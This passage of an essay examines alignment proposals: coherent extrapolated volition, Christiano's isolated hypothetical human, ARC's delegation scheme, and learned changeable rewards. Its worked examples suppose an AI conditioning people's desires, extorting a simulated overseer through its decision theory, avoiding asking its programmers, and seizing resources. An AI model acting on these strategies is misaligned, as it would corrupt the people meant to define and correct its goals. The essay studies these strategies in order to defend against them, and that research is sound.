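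Yudkowsky judges how far to trust an extrapolation by what he calls spread, muddle and distance, though he expects to replace all three with something better. Spread is unpredictability, as when a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is inconsistency, as when she would refuse the banana if she got one but complain if she didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. She would readily agree with a short-distance volition once someone explained it, would need long education and argument before a medium-distance one seemed obvious, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

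None of these measures detects manipulation. The student's conditioned desire may be predictable, consistent and easy to explain to her. If an influencer removed the student's mixed feelings about the screen, that would even reduce the muddle and give her wish more weight.

### What has to cohere

Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement between many extrapolated volitions that are neither muddled nor spread out on the matter, with no strong disagreement. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled preference held by 60%.

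Yudkowsky has some reasons to expect agreement. Many quarrels rest on factual mistakes that more knowledge would correct. Hatreds also tend to cancel out because each side in a conflict hates the other, while people who love everyone, like Gandhi, want compatible things. But he would not force agreement. He accepts that the answer may be "Humanity doesn't want anything in this sense", in which case the attempt should fail visibly and safely.

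Steering humanity into one narrow future would also require more agreement than keeping humanity out of one. As our future selves grow more distant from us, their recommendations lose force faster than their warnings. Suppose those distant selves would probably attach a huge value to cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp. Yudkowsky thinks this may be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

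These rules affect how many people an influencer has to change. Yudkowsky gives no formula, but suppose the weight of a wish is the number of people who hold it times its strength. Sixty people whose wish has a strength of 1 give it a weight of 60, and ten people whose wish has a strength of 7 give it a weight of 70. An influencer who wants to block what the sixty favour can therefore leave them alone and make ten others passionately opposed. An influencer can also weaken opposition to his own plans by making opponents ambivalent, because muddled opposition counts for less. That is probably easier than winning them over.

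A much smaller group could be enough under some rules for combining volitions. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, has suggested treating rival moral views as parties in a parliament, which bargain and can spend their limited influence on the decisions they care about most. In his original version, as a note of 2023 on the reference site Arbital describes it, the parties bargain against the prospect that one of them, chosen at random, becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg saw the danger in this. Suppose that 1% of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best available future would be good. For the other 99%, the lottery is worth at most

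0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is worse than nothing. They would concede almost anything to avoid it. Yudkowsky accepts the objection in the note and says that nobody should start from that lottery. An influencer who could turn one person in a hundred into such a fanatic would otherwise control the outcome.

### The first run and what follows it

The first run of the process is meant to determine what people would want to replace it with, not what the future will be like. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a constitution, or something that isn't an AI at all. If people would rather that nobody acted on their extrapolated volitions, the system should shut itself down. Yudkowsky values this design because programmers who wrote their own moral principles into an AI could leave humanity stuck with their mistakes.

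It also explains why he begins with a collective volition instead of having an AI grant each person's own wish. A collective process can end in handing everything over to individuals, but granting separate wishes provides no way to change the rules by which those wishes interact.

His change of mind after two days came from the same concern. If the first run has to respect rules of compromise, people may never agree enough to replace them. He therefore moved his rules about coherence and influence out of the first run, unless they could be included without making it too hard to change. Those rules included the special caution about advice from distant selves, so the run that chooses everything else might lack that caution.

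A procedure for choosing an AI's goal can succeed without being a theory of what value is, because it only has to find a goal that is good enough. A theory has to give the right verdict in every case it covers, so Sobel's objections to ideal advisors threaten it if even one comparison of lives goes wrong. Yudkowsky thinks it might be enough, for example, for the AI to be 99% confident that a perfect extrapolation would show between 78% and 82% of people agreeing on something. He also denies that the result would have any moral authority, and he would feel no obligation to change his opinion if the result conflicted with it.

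The later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, comes with a companion theory of what is right. According to this theory, when a person talks about what is right, she is talking about what her mind, as it is when she speaks, would want after extrapolation. If her mind had been different, what is right in her sense would still have been the same. This account is speaker-indexed, so it has the strength and weakness that such accounts had in the case of cruelty.

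The outcome of coherent extrapolated volition depends on whose minds the AI reads. If those people have been conditioned, the AI will pursue what they would want under extrapolation, regardless of what earlier speakers meant by "right".

### The date of reading

Arbital defines the goal as what currently existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as it does and consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly, and had more self-control. "Currently" could refer to the day the AI starts or to whatever day it next consults the definition.

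Suppose an AI starts work at the beginning of 2030 and plans for ten years. By the music student's extrapolated volition, a year of music scores 6 and a year at the screen scores 2. The AI could spend 2030 keeping her at the screen and conditioning her to want it. From 2031 on, music would score 1 and the screen 10 by her extrapolated volition, because the new desire would survive the extrapolation. The AI adds up the scores for all ten years.

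| When the AI reads her mind | Ten years of music, no conditioning | Conditioning, then the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the start of 2030 | 60 | 20 |
| At the start of every year, for that year's score | 60 | 92 |
| Once, at the start of 2031, for all ten years | 60 | 100 |

With a reading in 2030, the AI loses 40 points by conditioning her. With yearly readings it gains 32, so it has a reason to change her first and satisfy her afterwards. A single reading protects her only if it comes before the AI can act, as in the first row. In the last row the AI can prepare for the reading, and this is the worst of the three cases because the new ratings then apply even to the year in which it was conditioning her.

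An AI could also take yearly readings of what a person wants but judge its whole plan by the latest one. In 2030 it would then have no reason to condition her. But if it expected her to change her mind for the better by 2031, it would have a reason to prevent that year's reading, since it would judge the change by what she wanted in 2030.

Yudkowsky would have the programmers start from the billions of people "as they exist today", but also have the AI keep reading their volition after that. He says that our extrapolated volition may change as we make more decisions, and that where the future depends on those decisions, the AI should leave options open and wait for them. He expects people to eventually become wise enough to vote directly. These are good reasons not to tie humanity to its wishes on one day, but an AI that talks to people every day while it waits for their decisions can influence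 what they decide.

The proposal also contains a loop, which Yudkowsky says he has not solved. The AI predicts what people will come to value or regret, but what they come to value depends partly on what the AI does, which depends on its prediction. Suppose it predicts that people will love screens, provides screens, and so produces a population that loves them. Its prediction was correct, but if it had predicted a love of music and provided instruments, that prediction might have been correct too. Both predictions are consistent, and nothing in the loop determines which one the AI makes.

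The version on Arbital avoids part of the difficulty by counting only changes of mind that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better, rather than asking what people will actually think in a thousand years. The reasons given include that the AI would affect the answer, and that people left to themselves might by then have accidentally altered their own brains into a state of bliss. Counting only these changes excludes the effects of future conditioning, provided that the AI starts from minds it has not yet influenced.

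### What a fixed date keeps

A cutoff date in 2030 does not exclude influence from before 2030. If a company's recommendation system has given people a taste for the screen over ten years, the AI will include that taste in what it extrapolates from, and the taste may survive in anyone who does not wish to lose it. Arbital makes a related point about programmers with the example of the ancient Greeks, who would have asked for glorious deaths in battle if they had written their own values into a superintelligence. Extrapolation is meant to let them outgrow this wish, but whether they would depends on how much of their love of glory rested on ignorance.

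Announcing the date in advance would also encourage people to try to influence the result before then. A movement that expected everyone's volition to count in 2030 would have reason to recruit in 2029. Yudkowsky would like each person's choices to play some part in the extrapolation, but not in a way clear enough to tempt her to manipulate her own extrapolated vote. This obscurity would discourage amateurs, but it would do less to stop an earlier AI that could predict the extrapolation.

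Counting all living people equally also allows manipulation, because someone can change who is alive. A group can gain votes by having many children before the cutoff date. Arbital's reasons for including only living people are partly political. The boundary is simple, it includes everyone who might object to the project, and if people would want to include the dead or other mammals after extrapolation, they can still do so. A commenter there doubts that the boundary is so obvious. One person might want to weight people by their present influence, another to include everyone who has ever lived, and a third, who has many children, to count the people who would have existed in future generations.

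Each of these rules can be manipulated in a different way. Weighting by influence favors whoever gains wealth or power before the date. Including everyone who has ever lived would protect the result well, because the dead far outnumber the living and nobody can condition them any more. But it would have the serious drawback of counting the attitudes of the Greeks and the slaveholders. The AI would also have to reconstruct the minds of most of these people from very little evidence, so whoever controlled the records could influence its estimates.

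The fixed date settles hardly anything for people who are babies on that date. Yudkowsky observes that a six-month-old's mind contains no wish to become an adult human. Extrapolating from such a mind alone might produce a very capable infant. If the AI instead gives the baby a hypothetical childhood, most of what she ends up wanting will come from that childhood, and someone has to choose it. The parents deciding between music and athletics for their daughter faced the same problem, but here it would arise for every young child in the world.

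### Who arranges the arguments

The AI also has to choose the order in which people learn facts, hear arguments and interact with one another. The order of experiences could sway even a single ideal advisor, and in a population it can also determine whether people agree.

Suppose that 100 extrapolated people consider, one after another, whether music or the screen makes for a better life. Sixty lean towards music and forty towards the screen. Each person hears what the earlier ones concluded. If one side is ahead by two or more, she joins it; otherwise she follows her own leaning. If the first two people lean the same way, all 100 end up favouring that side. In a random order the screen would win about three times in ten, but someone who chose the order could make the screen win every time.

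Both outcomes end in perfect agreement, so agreement at the end of an extrapolation doesn't show that people would have reached the same agreement in a different order. Better-informed people would presumably defer to each other less than these do. But Yudkowsky deliberately includes social influence because he thinks it helps make people kinder, and removing it would lose that benefit.

Spread offers a defence, because the AI could run the discussion in many orders, find that music wins about 70% of the time and the screen about 30%, and conclude that people have no settled volition on the matter. The encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition*, which has the same title as Yudkowsky's document, quotes him as saying that where an extrapolation could settle in several places, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not try to decide itself. Someone who controlled a single order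 would then gain nothing. But the AI would also do less, and the more orders it has to consider, the fewer conclusions they may all share. Some agreement would probably remain, since hardly any sequence of arguments would lead people to want a machine to turn them into paperclips, which is the kind of case Arbital uses to illustrate coherence.

This defence requires someone to choose honestly which orders to include. Yudkowsky is wary of giving anyone such choices. He would let programmers try perhaps three definitions of what humanity wants, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, but he advises them against trying sixteen. He would also let the process itself vary how far it extrapolates, and try one alternative order of evaluation if the first fails. By the same measure, an AI that selects one of two acceptable steps at each of ten stages has 10 bits of influence, because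 it is choosing among 1,024 paths.

The fully informed people in the extrapolation may also answer strategically, like the student whom the AI threatened. The proposal on Arbital addresses one such case, which arises because it considers letting the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors approve or reject that of humanity as a whole. People who expected this check might adjust their wishes to pass it, so the AI is to delete any concern about being checked from the extrapolation. That would stop the check from influencing the answer it is meant to test. A threat against musicians would need a separate deletion, and whoever decided which concerns to delete would gain a new way to influence the result.

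### Small steps to a place nobody wanted

Even a process that takes only steps people approve of can lead to values they would hate. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2013 with a story about himself called "Mahatma Armstrong". He begins by wanting to be more altruistic. Once he cares more about other people, he decides to care more about animals too. Later versions of him find the distinction between animals and other living things arbitrary, and then the distinction between living things and everything else. The last version values all objects, is distressed that living things keep destroying one another and the rocks around them, and sets out to end all life to preserve everything else.

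Each version of Armstrong chose to become the next, but the original would still reject the final one, and he sees no reason to give its values credit for having grown out of his. This can happen without an influencer, but an AI could also steer the process by picking each next step from several that Armstrong would accept. It could lead him far from his original values without ever offering him a step he would refuse.

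Yudkowsky's rules about distance would block some of this. Ending all life should need overwhelming agreement, because it is a specific, drastic action advised by a self whom the present Armstrong would find close to incomprehensible. But distance reduces the weight of warnings less than the weight of proposals. The last Armstrong might object to farming, quarrying and having children, and the AI is supposed to listen carefully when a distant self says no. If the first run leaves these rules out, as Yudkowsky's revision allows, it may lack even the protection against drastic actions.

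The natural remedy is to show the original person the final result and let him refuse it. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He is uneasy about this because he doubts that people in the past should have a veto over the future. He thinks many Americans of 1800, including most abolitionists, would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and he expects something about any good future to horrify us too. A veto strong enough to stop the last Armstrong might also have prevented the abolition of slavery.

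The judge is also a real person whom an AI could influence. Allowing only a yes or no answer limits the damage, since a corrupted judge could approve a bad outcome or block a good one but could not design a different one. According to Arbital, even looking at the simulated future might be dangerous, because it could contain material that takes over the viewer's mind.

### Choosing how to reflect

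Armstrong's path is one of many that begin from the same man. He could have started with a wish for courage, or talked to different people. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Fred, whom he also imagines as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI. After years of study, different possible versions of Fred would write different AIs. The instructions to know more and think faster don't determine which version to use. As *Coherent extrapolated dreaming* notes, the proposal suggests which changes lead to wisdom but does not spell them out.

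Asking which idealization is best leads back to Lillehammer's regress about what gives ideal conditions their authority. Each group of idealized people may well recommend the process that produced it. Yudkowsky recognizes that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each best by its own criterion. He would accept any that gives people a good world to live in. This is reasonable for someone choosing a procedure, but it leaves the choice between those worlds to whoever selects the starting definition.

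In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) opposes views on which a person's task is to approximate the self she would become under ideal conditions. He thinks she can't do this forever and has to create herself, often in the here and now. On this view, the music student cannot settle whether to be a musician just by predicting what an improved version of herself would say. At some point she has to decide, and her decision helps determine which self she could approximate.

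This suggests letting people choose their own process of reflection. Yudkowsky's definition already includes something like this, since he wants the extrapolation to proceed as we wish. The AI first asks which of Fred's desires Fred would want it to take into account, and then what those desires imply. A person who distrusts her temper could have the AI leave it out. Another who wants to hear from her critics before her friends could ask for that order. Each would then have a reason to accept the results that she would not have if strangers had designed the process.

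But the person who chooses has to be the actual person, or someone extrapolated from her. Yudkowsky says we can't define wisdom as whatever we would call wisdom if we were wiser, because that definition refers to itself. We can ask what someone would call wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, let that slightly wiser person choose the next standard, and repeat. The extrapolation has to start from what he calls "the foothills of your current self", so anyone who can influence the actual person can affect every later step.

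Suppose the conditioner knows that the AI will ask the student which of her desires to count. He has already given her a desire for the screen, and now he trains her to regard that desire as the truest part of her and her love of music as something her parents forced on her. She asks the AI to count her desire for the screen and ignore her love of music. A process designed by strangers might have kept both desires and weighed them against each other.

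Or suppose that a sect has taught a woman never to listen to outsiders, and she wants the AI to extrapolate her using only the sect's own books. If the AI does as she asks, the sect has decided the result, but if it adds other books, it has replaced her process with somebody else's. Yudkowsky's answer to some cases of this kind is that the AI need not take a refusal at face value when the person's volition is muddled, as when someone looking for a diamond refuses to consider that it might be in box B, but would be indignant to find box A empty. This helps if the sect has made a promise that will visibly fail, but it may not help if the sect has taught her to want obedience for its own sake, because she may never be disappointed.

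Fixing a date can protect people's choice of how to reflect as well as their desires. They could make that choice before a powerful AI can talk to them, and the AI would have to use it. They would be choosing without much idea of what the arguments will be, and they could not benefit from later advice on how to think. Limiting everyone to the changes listed on Arbital would also leave less room for interference, since the woman in the sect could not refuse to hear facts. But the designers would then be deciding how she should reflect, without her agreement.

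## Christiano's isolated hypothetical human

If an AI reads people's minds as they were on a fixed date, later conditioning can't affect what it reads, but someone must still choose the facts, arguments and company those minds encounter during the extrapolation. Christiano's (2012) *A formalization of indirect normativity* gives that choice to the hypothetical person herself and defines the whole process mathematically. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for specifying how an AI's goal could be found without stating the goal.

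Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, presented the proposal on LessWrong in *Formalizing value extrapolation*. He claimed only that it was, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously have terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control an AI, and he warned that nobody would want to run an AI with these values. He hoped that a precise proposal would attract precise objections, and LessWrong readers raised many.

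### The person, the computer and the output

The definition has four steps:

1. Record a particular person's brain in detail. Let H be the model of that brain that a brute-force search through possible models would find to explain the recordings. Nobody has to carry out the search, because the definition only needs it to have a result.
2. Let T be an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory. Christiano says that the mathematical definition of a Turing machine would do, and so would a version of the programming language Python that never ran out of memory.
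3. Let H use T for as long as she needs to decide what the AI should aim at.
4. Let her output determine the AI's utility, the quantity that the AI tries to make as large as possible.

One reader imagined spending a lifetime in a box with a single moral question, and thought he might go mad after ten years or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that H, who has an unlimited computer, would probably begin by making herself a very pleasant place to work. Though cut off from the real world, she could also create company, such as copies of herself or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

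*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes the proposal with the simpler version of step 4, in which the output is a program that takes a description of a possible history of the world and returns a score. Christiano himself said H would probably output only a number, which the AI would try to make high. H could use T to simulate the AI and return a high number if the simulated AI behaved well. He hoped this would let H direct the AI in detail, for instance by rewarding it for replacing itself with a different sort of agent.

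### What later influence cannot reach

Suppose the music student has her brain recorded at the start of 2030, when she rates music at 6 and the screen at 2, and H outputs a scoring program. In 2031 the AI conditions the actual student to love the screen. Under coherent extrapolated volition with yearly readings, the AI gained 32 points this way. Here it gains nothing, because the 2030 recordings and the rules of T already determine what H would output. The AI can't change that output, just as it can't change the thousandth digit of pi. If it destroyed the recordings, it might be unable to work out its goal, but the goal would be the same.

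The definition also covers everything that happens to H while she reflects. She chooses what to read, whom to consult and in what order, and the AI cannot arrange these steps for her. The proposal is therefore a stronger attempt to shut out influence than coherent extrapolated volition.

As with any fixed date, H keeps the effects of any conditioning from before the recordings. An earlier AI could also persuade the designers to record someone else.

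### Dependence without causation

A choice can be correlated with an earlier event without causing it. Suppose that on Monday a woman runs an exact copy of a chess program to predict how the program will open its next game. She writes down 10 if she predicts that it will open with the king's pawn, and 1 if she predicts any other move. The original program plays on Tuesday, and nothing it does can change what she wrote. But the number is 10 if it opens with the king's pawn, and 1 otherwise. If the program were choosing its moves to make the number high, and had a correct description of how she chose the number, it would have a reason to open with the king's pawn.

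A reader of *Formalizing value extrapolation* objected that Christiano's AI might be in the position of the chess program. H knows that an AI will act on her output, and with an unlimited computer she may be able to predict what that AI will do. The AI might then favour choices that correlate with her specifying an easily satisfied goal. The reader thought this was a strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever kind of output the hypothetical person produces.

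Unlike the fully informed student, H can't receive a threat against musicians, but she can work out that the AI would carry one out. Suppose she has to specify either a music goal, on which the AI can score at most 4, or a screen goal, on which it can easily score 10. The AI has not yet worked out which she would specify. It can adopt a mild policy of leaving musicians alone, or a harsh policy of persecuting them if the goal turns out to be music. Persecuting them would lower its score by 1 point. H cares about musicians, so she specifies the screen goal if she predicts the harsh policy and the music goal if she predicts the mild one. Her predictions are right 90% of the time.

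| The AI's policy | Score if the goal is music | Score if the goal is the screen | Average, given H's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 4 | 10 | 4.6 |
| Harsh | 3 | 10 | 9.3 |

The AI's choice of policy depends on its decision theory, the rule by which it compares its options. Causal decision theory ranks options by their effects. The AI's choice has no effect on H's output, so an AI that uses causal decision theory compares the two policies for each goal separately. The mild policy is better if the goal is music and just as good if the goal is the screen, so the AI adopts it.

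Evidential decision theory ranks options by how well things go on average given that one chooses them. Adopting the harsh policy gives the AI strong evidence that H predicted this and specified the easy goal, so the AI prefers the harsh policy, with an average of 9.3, to the alternative, with 4.6. It would still prefer the harsh policy if H's predictions were right only 54% of the time.

Under logical decision theories, an agent should choose as if it were settling the result of its own decision procedure wherever that procedure is computed. If H makes her prediction by running or closely modelling the AI's procedure, these theories also recommend the harsh policy. They differ from the evidential theory if she predicts well for some other reason, such as knowing that a certain company tends to build ruthless systems. The AI's choice would then still be evidence about her output, but her output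 would not depend on the AI's procedure.

Causal decision theory gives less protection than the table suggests. If H runs a copy of the AI, the copy's choice causes her output, so an AI that can't tell whether it is the original or the copy may adopt the harsh policy for ordinary causal reasons.

### Whether H can keep the AI out

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied that the outer AI does not control the program containing H if that program does not listen to it. The program should take no input and should output its result blindly. Researchers sometimes propose confining a dangerous AI to a box, but here the people are in the box and have to keep the AI out. The people inside should not run a copy of the AI, for the same reason that they should not run any other dangerous AI. The commenter added that the AI's job is to control how well the world scores, and that it must not control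 the people who write the scoring rule.

This works if H outputs a scoring program without trying to predict the AI's policy. Her choice of goal then doesn't depend on that policy, and the AI only loses a point by being harsh. But a careful person would want to know what an AI might do with a goal before specifying it, so she has a reason to predict the AI. She would also soon learn that she was hypothetical by using a computer with unlimited power.

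The reply fits Christiano's version, which uses a single number, much less well. The AI can make the number high only if the number depends on what the AI does, and it does so through H's simulation of the AI. A purely causal reasoner that was sure it was not the simulated copy would regard the number as settled and have no reason to prefer one action to another. So this version needs an AI that responds to dependence without causation, or at least one that suspects it may be the copy, and the objection applies to exactly these AIs.

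One participant described the hoped-for result as a trade. The AI cares only about the number, while H and her companions care about our world but cannot act in it, so the AI makes our world good in return for a high number. In the harsh policy, the AI uses their dependence on it to extort a high number.

H could protect herself by ignoring threats while still rewarding good behaviour. If she specified the music goal regardless of what she predicted, the AI would score 4 with the mild policy and 3 with the harsh one, so it would not benefit from extortion. But to ignore threats, she would need to define what counts as a threat. In *An argument against indirect normativity*, a later discussion on the same forum, one participant doubts that anyone can clearly distinguish blackmail from hard bargaining. He thinks H's team could refuse to bargain until they understood it well enough.

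That discussion began with a related argument about "basilisks", the forum's name for cases in which merely thinking about a possible AI lets that AI put pressure on the thinker. The person who raised the argument chose not to spell it out in public, but he reported that Christiano had agreed it was serious. Another participant answered that a remote attacker could use blackmail to take over any AI with a logical decision theory, whether or not its goal was indirect. He thought an AI with a causal decision theory would also be vulnerable to agents that could credibly commit in advance, and he said nobody yet knew how to describe a stable arrangement in which blackmail fails.

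Alternatively, Christiano suggests in *Indirect decision theory* that the idealized person could rate actions instead of whole worlds, and the AI would take the action with the highest expected rating. She would decide during her reflection how to treat correlations like these, so the designers would not have to choose a decision theory in advance. An AI that followed this rule literally would average over the ratings she might give each action, without treating its own choice as evidence about them. It would have no reason to adopt the harsh policy, which she would presumably rate very low. Christiano admits that the approach may not be workable, since an advanced AI may not choose by rating every action in turn.

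### Estimating an answer that nobody can compute

An AI can't run an unlimited computer, so it has to estimate what H would say. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares her output to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2^100, which is easy to define but infeasible to count. Mathematicians can still estimate that number because a theorem implies that roughly one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers below the limit is prime, but there is no such theorem for estimating what a person would conclude after centuries of thought.

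Christiano hoped that an AI could work out what H would output at least as well as we can. We don't know exactly what that would be, but we are confident that she would object to torture, and an AI capable of the same reasoning would avoid torturing people.

In response, a critic on LessWrong proposed replacing the brain recordings in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from them that no real computer can turn back into the recordings. The definition can still begin with an unlimited search that recovers them, so it picks out the same person and the same output. We can still say that H would probably object to torture, because we know where the hash came from. An AI that had only the formal definition could not work this out. So a definition can specify the goal completely and still give the AI almost no information about it.

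The AI could observe people or ask them questions, as Christiano suggested. The critic doubted that an AI with only a formal definition would know what to ask, and we would have trouble answering because we can't formally define "torture" either. If the AI managed to ask, actual people's answers would be its evidence about H, so conditioning those people could mislead the AI about H's output without changing the output itself. An AI aiming at H's real output has no reason to spoil its own evidence, but other people may have one.

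Even small errors may matter when an AI searches for the highest score. If it compares millions of plans, the top-scoring plan is likely to be one it has overrated. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* warns that a world optimized for an approximation of the right goal could look extremely different from one optimized for the goal itself.

The AI would also have to act before it had a good estimate of what H would say. Energy and computing power would help it improve that estimate and are useful for almost any other goal, so it might seize them and harm people before it learned that H would object. One LessWrong participant thought an AI clever enough to take over the world for this purpose would also be clever enough to do so without destroying it. He was more worried that, with realistic computing power at the start, it would do nothing.

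### The wrong person, or the right one gone astray

The definition may pick out somebody other than the intended person. Many models could fit the same recordings and still behave differently in situations the recordings don't cover. An hour of brain scans shows very little about how the student would handle a century in a world of her own making. Two models might both match everything she did in the scanner, yet one might come to favour music and the other the screen. The search would return one of them, and the definition provides no way to check whether it is the right one.

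A later proposal, QACI, has a similar problem. It defines an AI's goal by the answer someone would have given if she had received a different question. The AI therefore has to find the question and answer as data inside a mathematically described world. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* says that in other worlds its method of finding them would return "garbage" the vast majority of the time. The hope is that it would succeed often enough to outweigh the failures.

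Designers would also have to decide how much of the person to model. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but someone who could never be hungry might lose some of her sympathy for people who are. Over hundreds of subjective years, this choice could change her conclusions. Because it looks technical, someone who wanted to influence the outcome could argue for one option without mentioning values.

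Even if the model is accurate, H's early choices about where to live and whom to create will affect her later ones, so her conclusions will be path dependent although no outsider picks the path. She might create an attractive companion, lose interest in the task and never answer. She might decide that selfishness is right and tell the AI to serve her and the other simulated people instead of us. She might hang the computer by accident, with catastrophic results for the real world. Christiano suggested stopping any program that ran for more than, say, a million years, but he also wanted H to be able to run arbitrarily long programs, which any time limit would prevent.

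Isolating H keeps an AI from corrupting her, but it also prevents anyone else from helping her. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal merely formalizes a way to hand the problem to simulated people, who must do all the hard work. It recommends using neuroscience to identify the human decision procedure, then idealizing that procedure by its own criteria. The designers could then examine each step, but they would have to make the choices that Christiano leaves to H, and unlike H, they would be exposed to outside influence.

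### Delegating to tomorrow's self

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published *Eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. The report is about getting an AI to say what it knows. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond and can predict what the security camera will show. If a thief tampers with the camera, the AI may know that the diamond is gone even though the picture looks normal. Training the AI to give answers people approve of might only teach it to say what people would believe after seeing the picture.

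One section of the report assumes that someone has solved this problem and uses the honest answers to define a goal. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* quotes the definition, which works roughly as follows:

1. The AI answers a person's questions about what would happen to her over the next 24 hours, and about the histories of the people she might become.
2. From the possibilities the AI is considering, she picks the people to whom she would most like to delegate. Usually these are versions of herself in the near future, but she may choose someone wiser.
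3. Those people choose delegates in the same way, and the process repeats many times.
4. The later delegates understand far more, so they can judge the long-term consequences of what the AI does now. The first person adopts their judgement.

Christiano gave two main reasons for changing the definition. First, an AI able to gain power might not be able to reason about the abstract mathematics of the 2012 version. It should be easier to predict ordinary people, and futures that any power-seeking AI would have to understand anyway. Second, he worried that hypothetical humans in circumstances very unlike ours might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. Ideally, nobody in the new version would have reason to suspect that she was a hypothetical person responsible for choosing the AI's goal.

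The new version gives up isolation, because the AI's actions help determine which future people exist. It instead protects each person by letting her refuse to delegate to a version of herself she distrusts. Suppose that on Monday the music student learns that one possible Tuesday self would have spent the day being conditioned. If she refuses to delegate to that self, the AI gains nothing by conditioning her. Since she can ask how each possible self came about, she can apply her own history condition, and the designers don't have to define manipulation for her.

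This requires the AI to answer honestly, and *Eliciting latent knowledge* aims only at fairly straightforward questions, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. Those probably include whether someone paired the screen with small rewards, but not whether a persuasive conversation was manipulative. Gradual change is also a danger. If the AI raised her rating of the screen by 0.02 a day, the rating would go from 2 to 10 in 400 days, and each day's student might see nothing alarming in the next day's student.

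A commenter on the same page worries about what people already want. He says that he would rather not have some of his own desires, and that other people truly want to hurt somebody to get ahead. Such people, he worries, might delegate only to versions of themselves who still wanted that. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, someone apparently on ARC's side replies that the work is not meant to replace people's own decisions about how to reflect. In this person's view, AI should give people time and safety to work out what they want, and people should decide when and how AI takes part in that process.

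The delegates may also answer strategically. If they report that the AI has failed them, the AI can use the report as a reason to bring about a different future. Christiano recognized that some delegates might discover an early mistake and keep quiet, because reporting it would mean that they never existed. He did not think the strongest form of the idea could work, and he was unsure how to handle the problem.

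## AI systems that learn a changeable reward

An AI that learns its goal from actual people while working for them can change those people, whereas an AI cannot influence Christiano's isolated person. Whether the AI benefits from changing them depends on how their answers, ratings and corrections affect its goal.

### An agent that would rather not ask

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that learns its values by asking questions and can predict the answers. Its present values may give it a reason to steer what it learns, and Armstrong calls this steering motivated value selection. The agent could question someone who is tired, phrase a question ambiguously, or pick an example that tends to get a reaction favorable to its present values.

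In his main example, the agent thinks it equally likely that only cakes are valuable and that only deaths are. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmers which is right. Suppose it judges its later actions by its present, evenly divided values. If the programmers say "cake", it will bake one cake, which it now values at 0.5. If they say "death", it will cause three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1 on average, less than the 1.5 it gets by causing three deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask.

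The agent should instead judge each outcome by the values it will have learned in that outcome. Asking is then worth 1 if the answer is "cake" and 3 if the answer is "death". The average of 2 is better than 1.5, so the agent asks.

This repair fails if the agent can already tell that the programmers will say "cake". Asking would then lead to one cake and a score of 1, while the agent could still score 1.5 by staying unsure. Armstrong's remedy is to require an agent to value now whatever it knows it will come to value. More exactly, no action may change the average probability the agent expects to give to any set of values. An answer can move the agent's probability for a set of values from 0.5 to 0 or 1, but the average over the possible answers must stay at 0.5 whatever the agent does. He calls this "conservation of expected ethics".

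An agent that meets this requirement can still have a reason not to ask which goal is right. Suppose it can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know whether cake or death is the easy one. If asked, the programmers would tell it that the hard one is right. Cake and death are still equally likely to be the right answer on average, so the agent meets the requirement. But hearing the answer would lower its expected score from 1.5 to 1, so it prefers not to ask. Armstrong therefore requires the average to stay the same given any fact, such as the fact that cakes are easy. He admits that nobody knows how to design such an agent.

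He also offers a cruder method, which compensates the agent whenever its goal changes. The designers subtract the agent's expected score on the new goal and add the expected score it would have had on the old one. Suppose an AI serves the music student by her original ratings and has an expected score of 6. If she came to love the screen and the AI adopted her new ratings, its expected score would be 10. With compensation, its total would be 10 − 10 + 6 = 6, so it gains nothing by either conditioning her or keeping her as she is.

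The drawback is that the AI gives no weight to anything it will value only later. An AI that expected to switch from her screen ratings to her music ratings tomorrow would sell her piano tonight to buy a slightly better screen. It would also have no reason to preserve the mechanism that lets people change its goal.

### When an answer is only evidence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give a general condition under which an agent cannot affect its own goal. Let R be a possible goal, μ a possible environment, and h the complete record of what the agent did and observed. A learning process says how probable each goal is given each record. It is uninfluenceable if it has this form:

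> P(R | h) = the sum, over all environments μ, of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

The environment alone determines how probable each goal is, and the record only helps the agent work out which environment it is in. The agent's actions can therefore change what it knows about its goal but not the goal itself.

Suppose an AI can arrange one hour for the music student. It thinks she is equally likely to have her original ratings (music 6, screen 2) or the later ones (music 1, screen 10). If it asks her honestly and does what she says, it scores 6 half the time and 10 half the time, or 8 on average. It could also pressure her into answering "screen" regardless of her ratings.

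| What the AI does | Average score if her answer creates the goal | Average score if her answer is evidence of her ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Asks honestly | 8 | 8 |
| Forces the answer "screen" | 10 | 6 |

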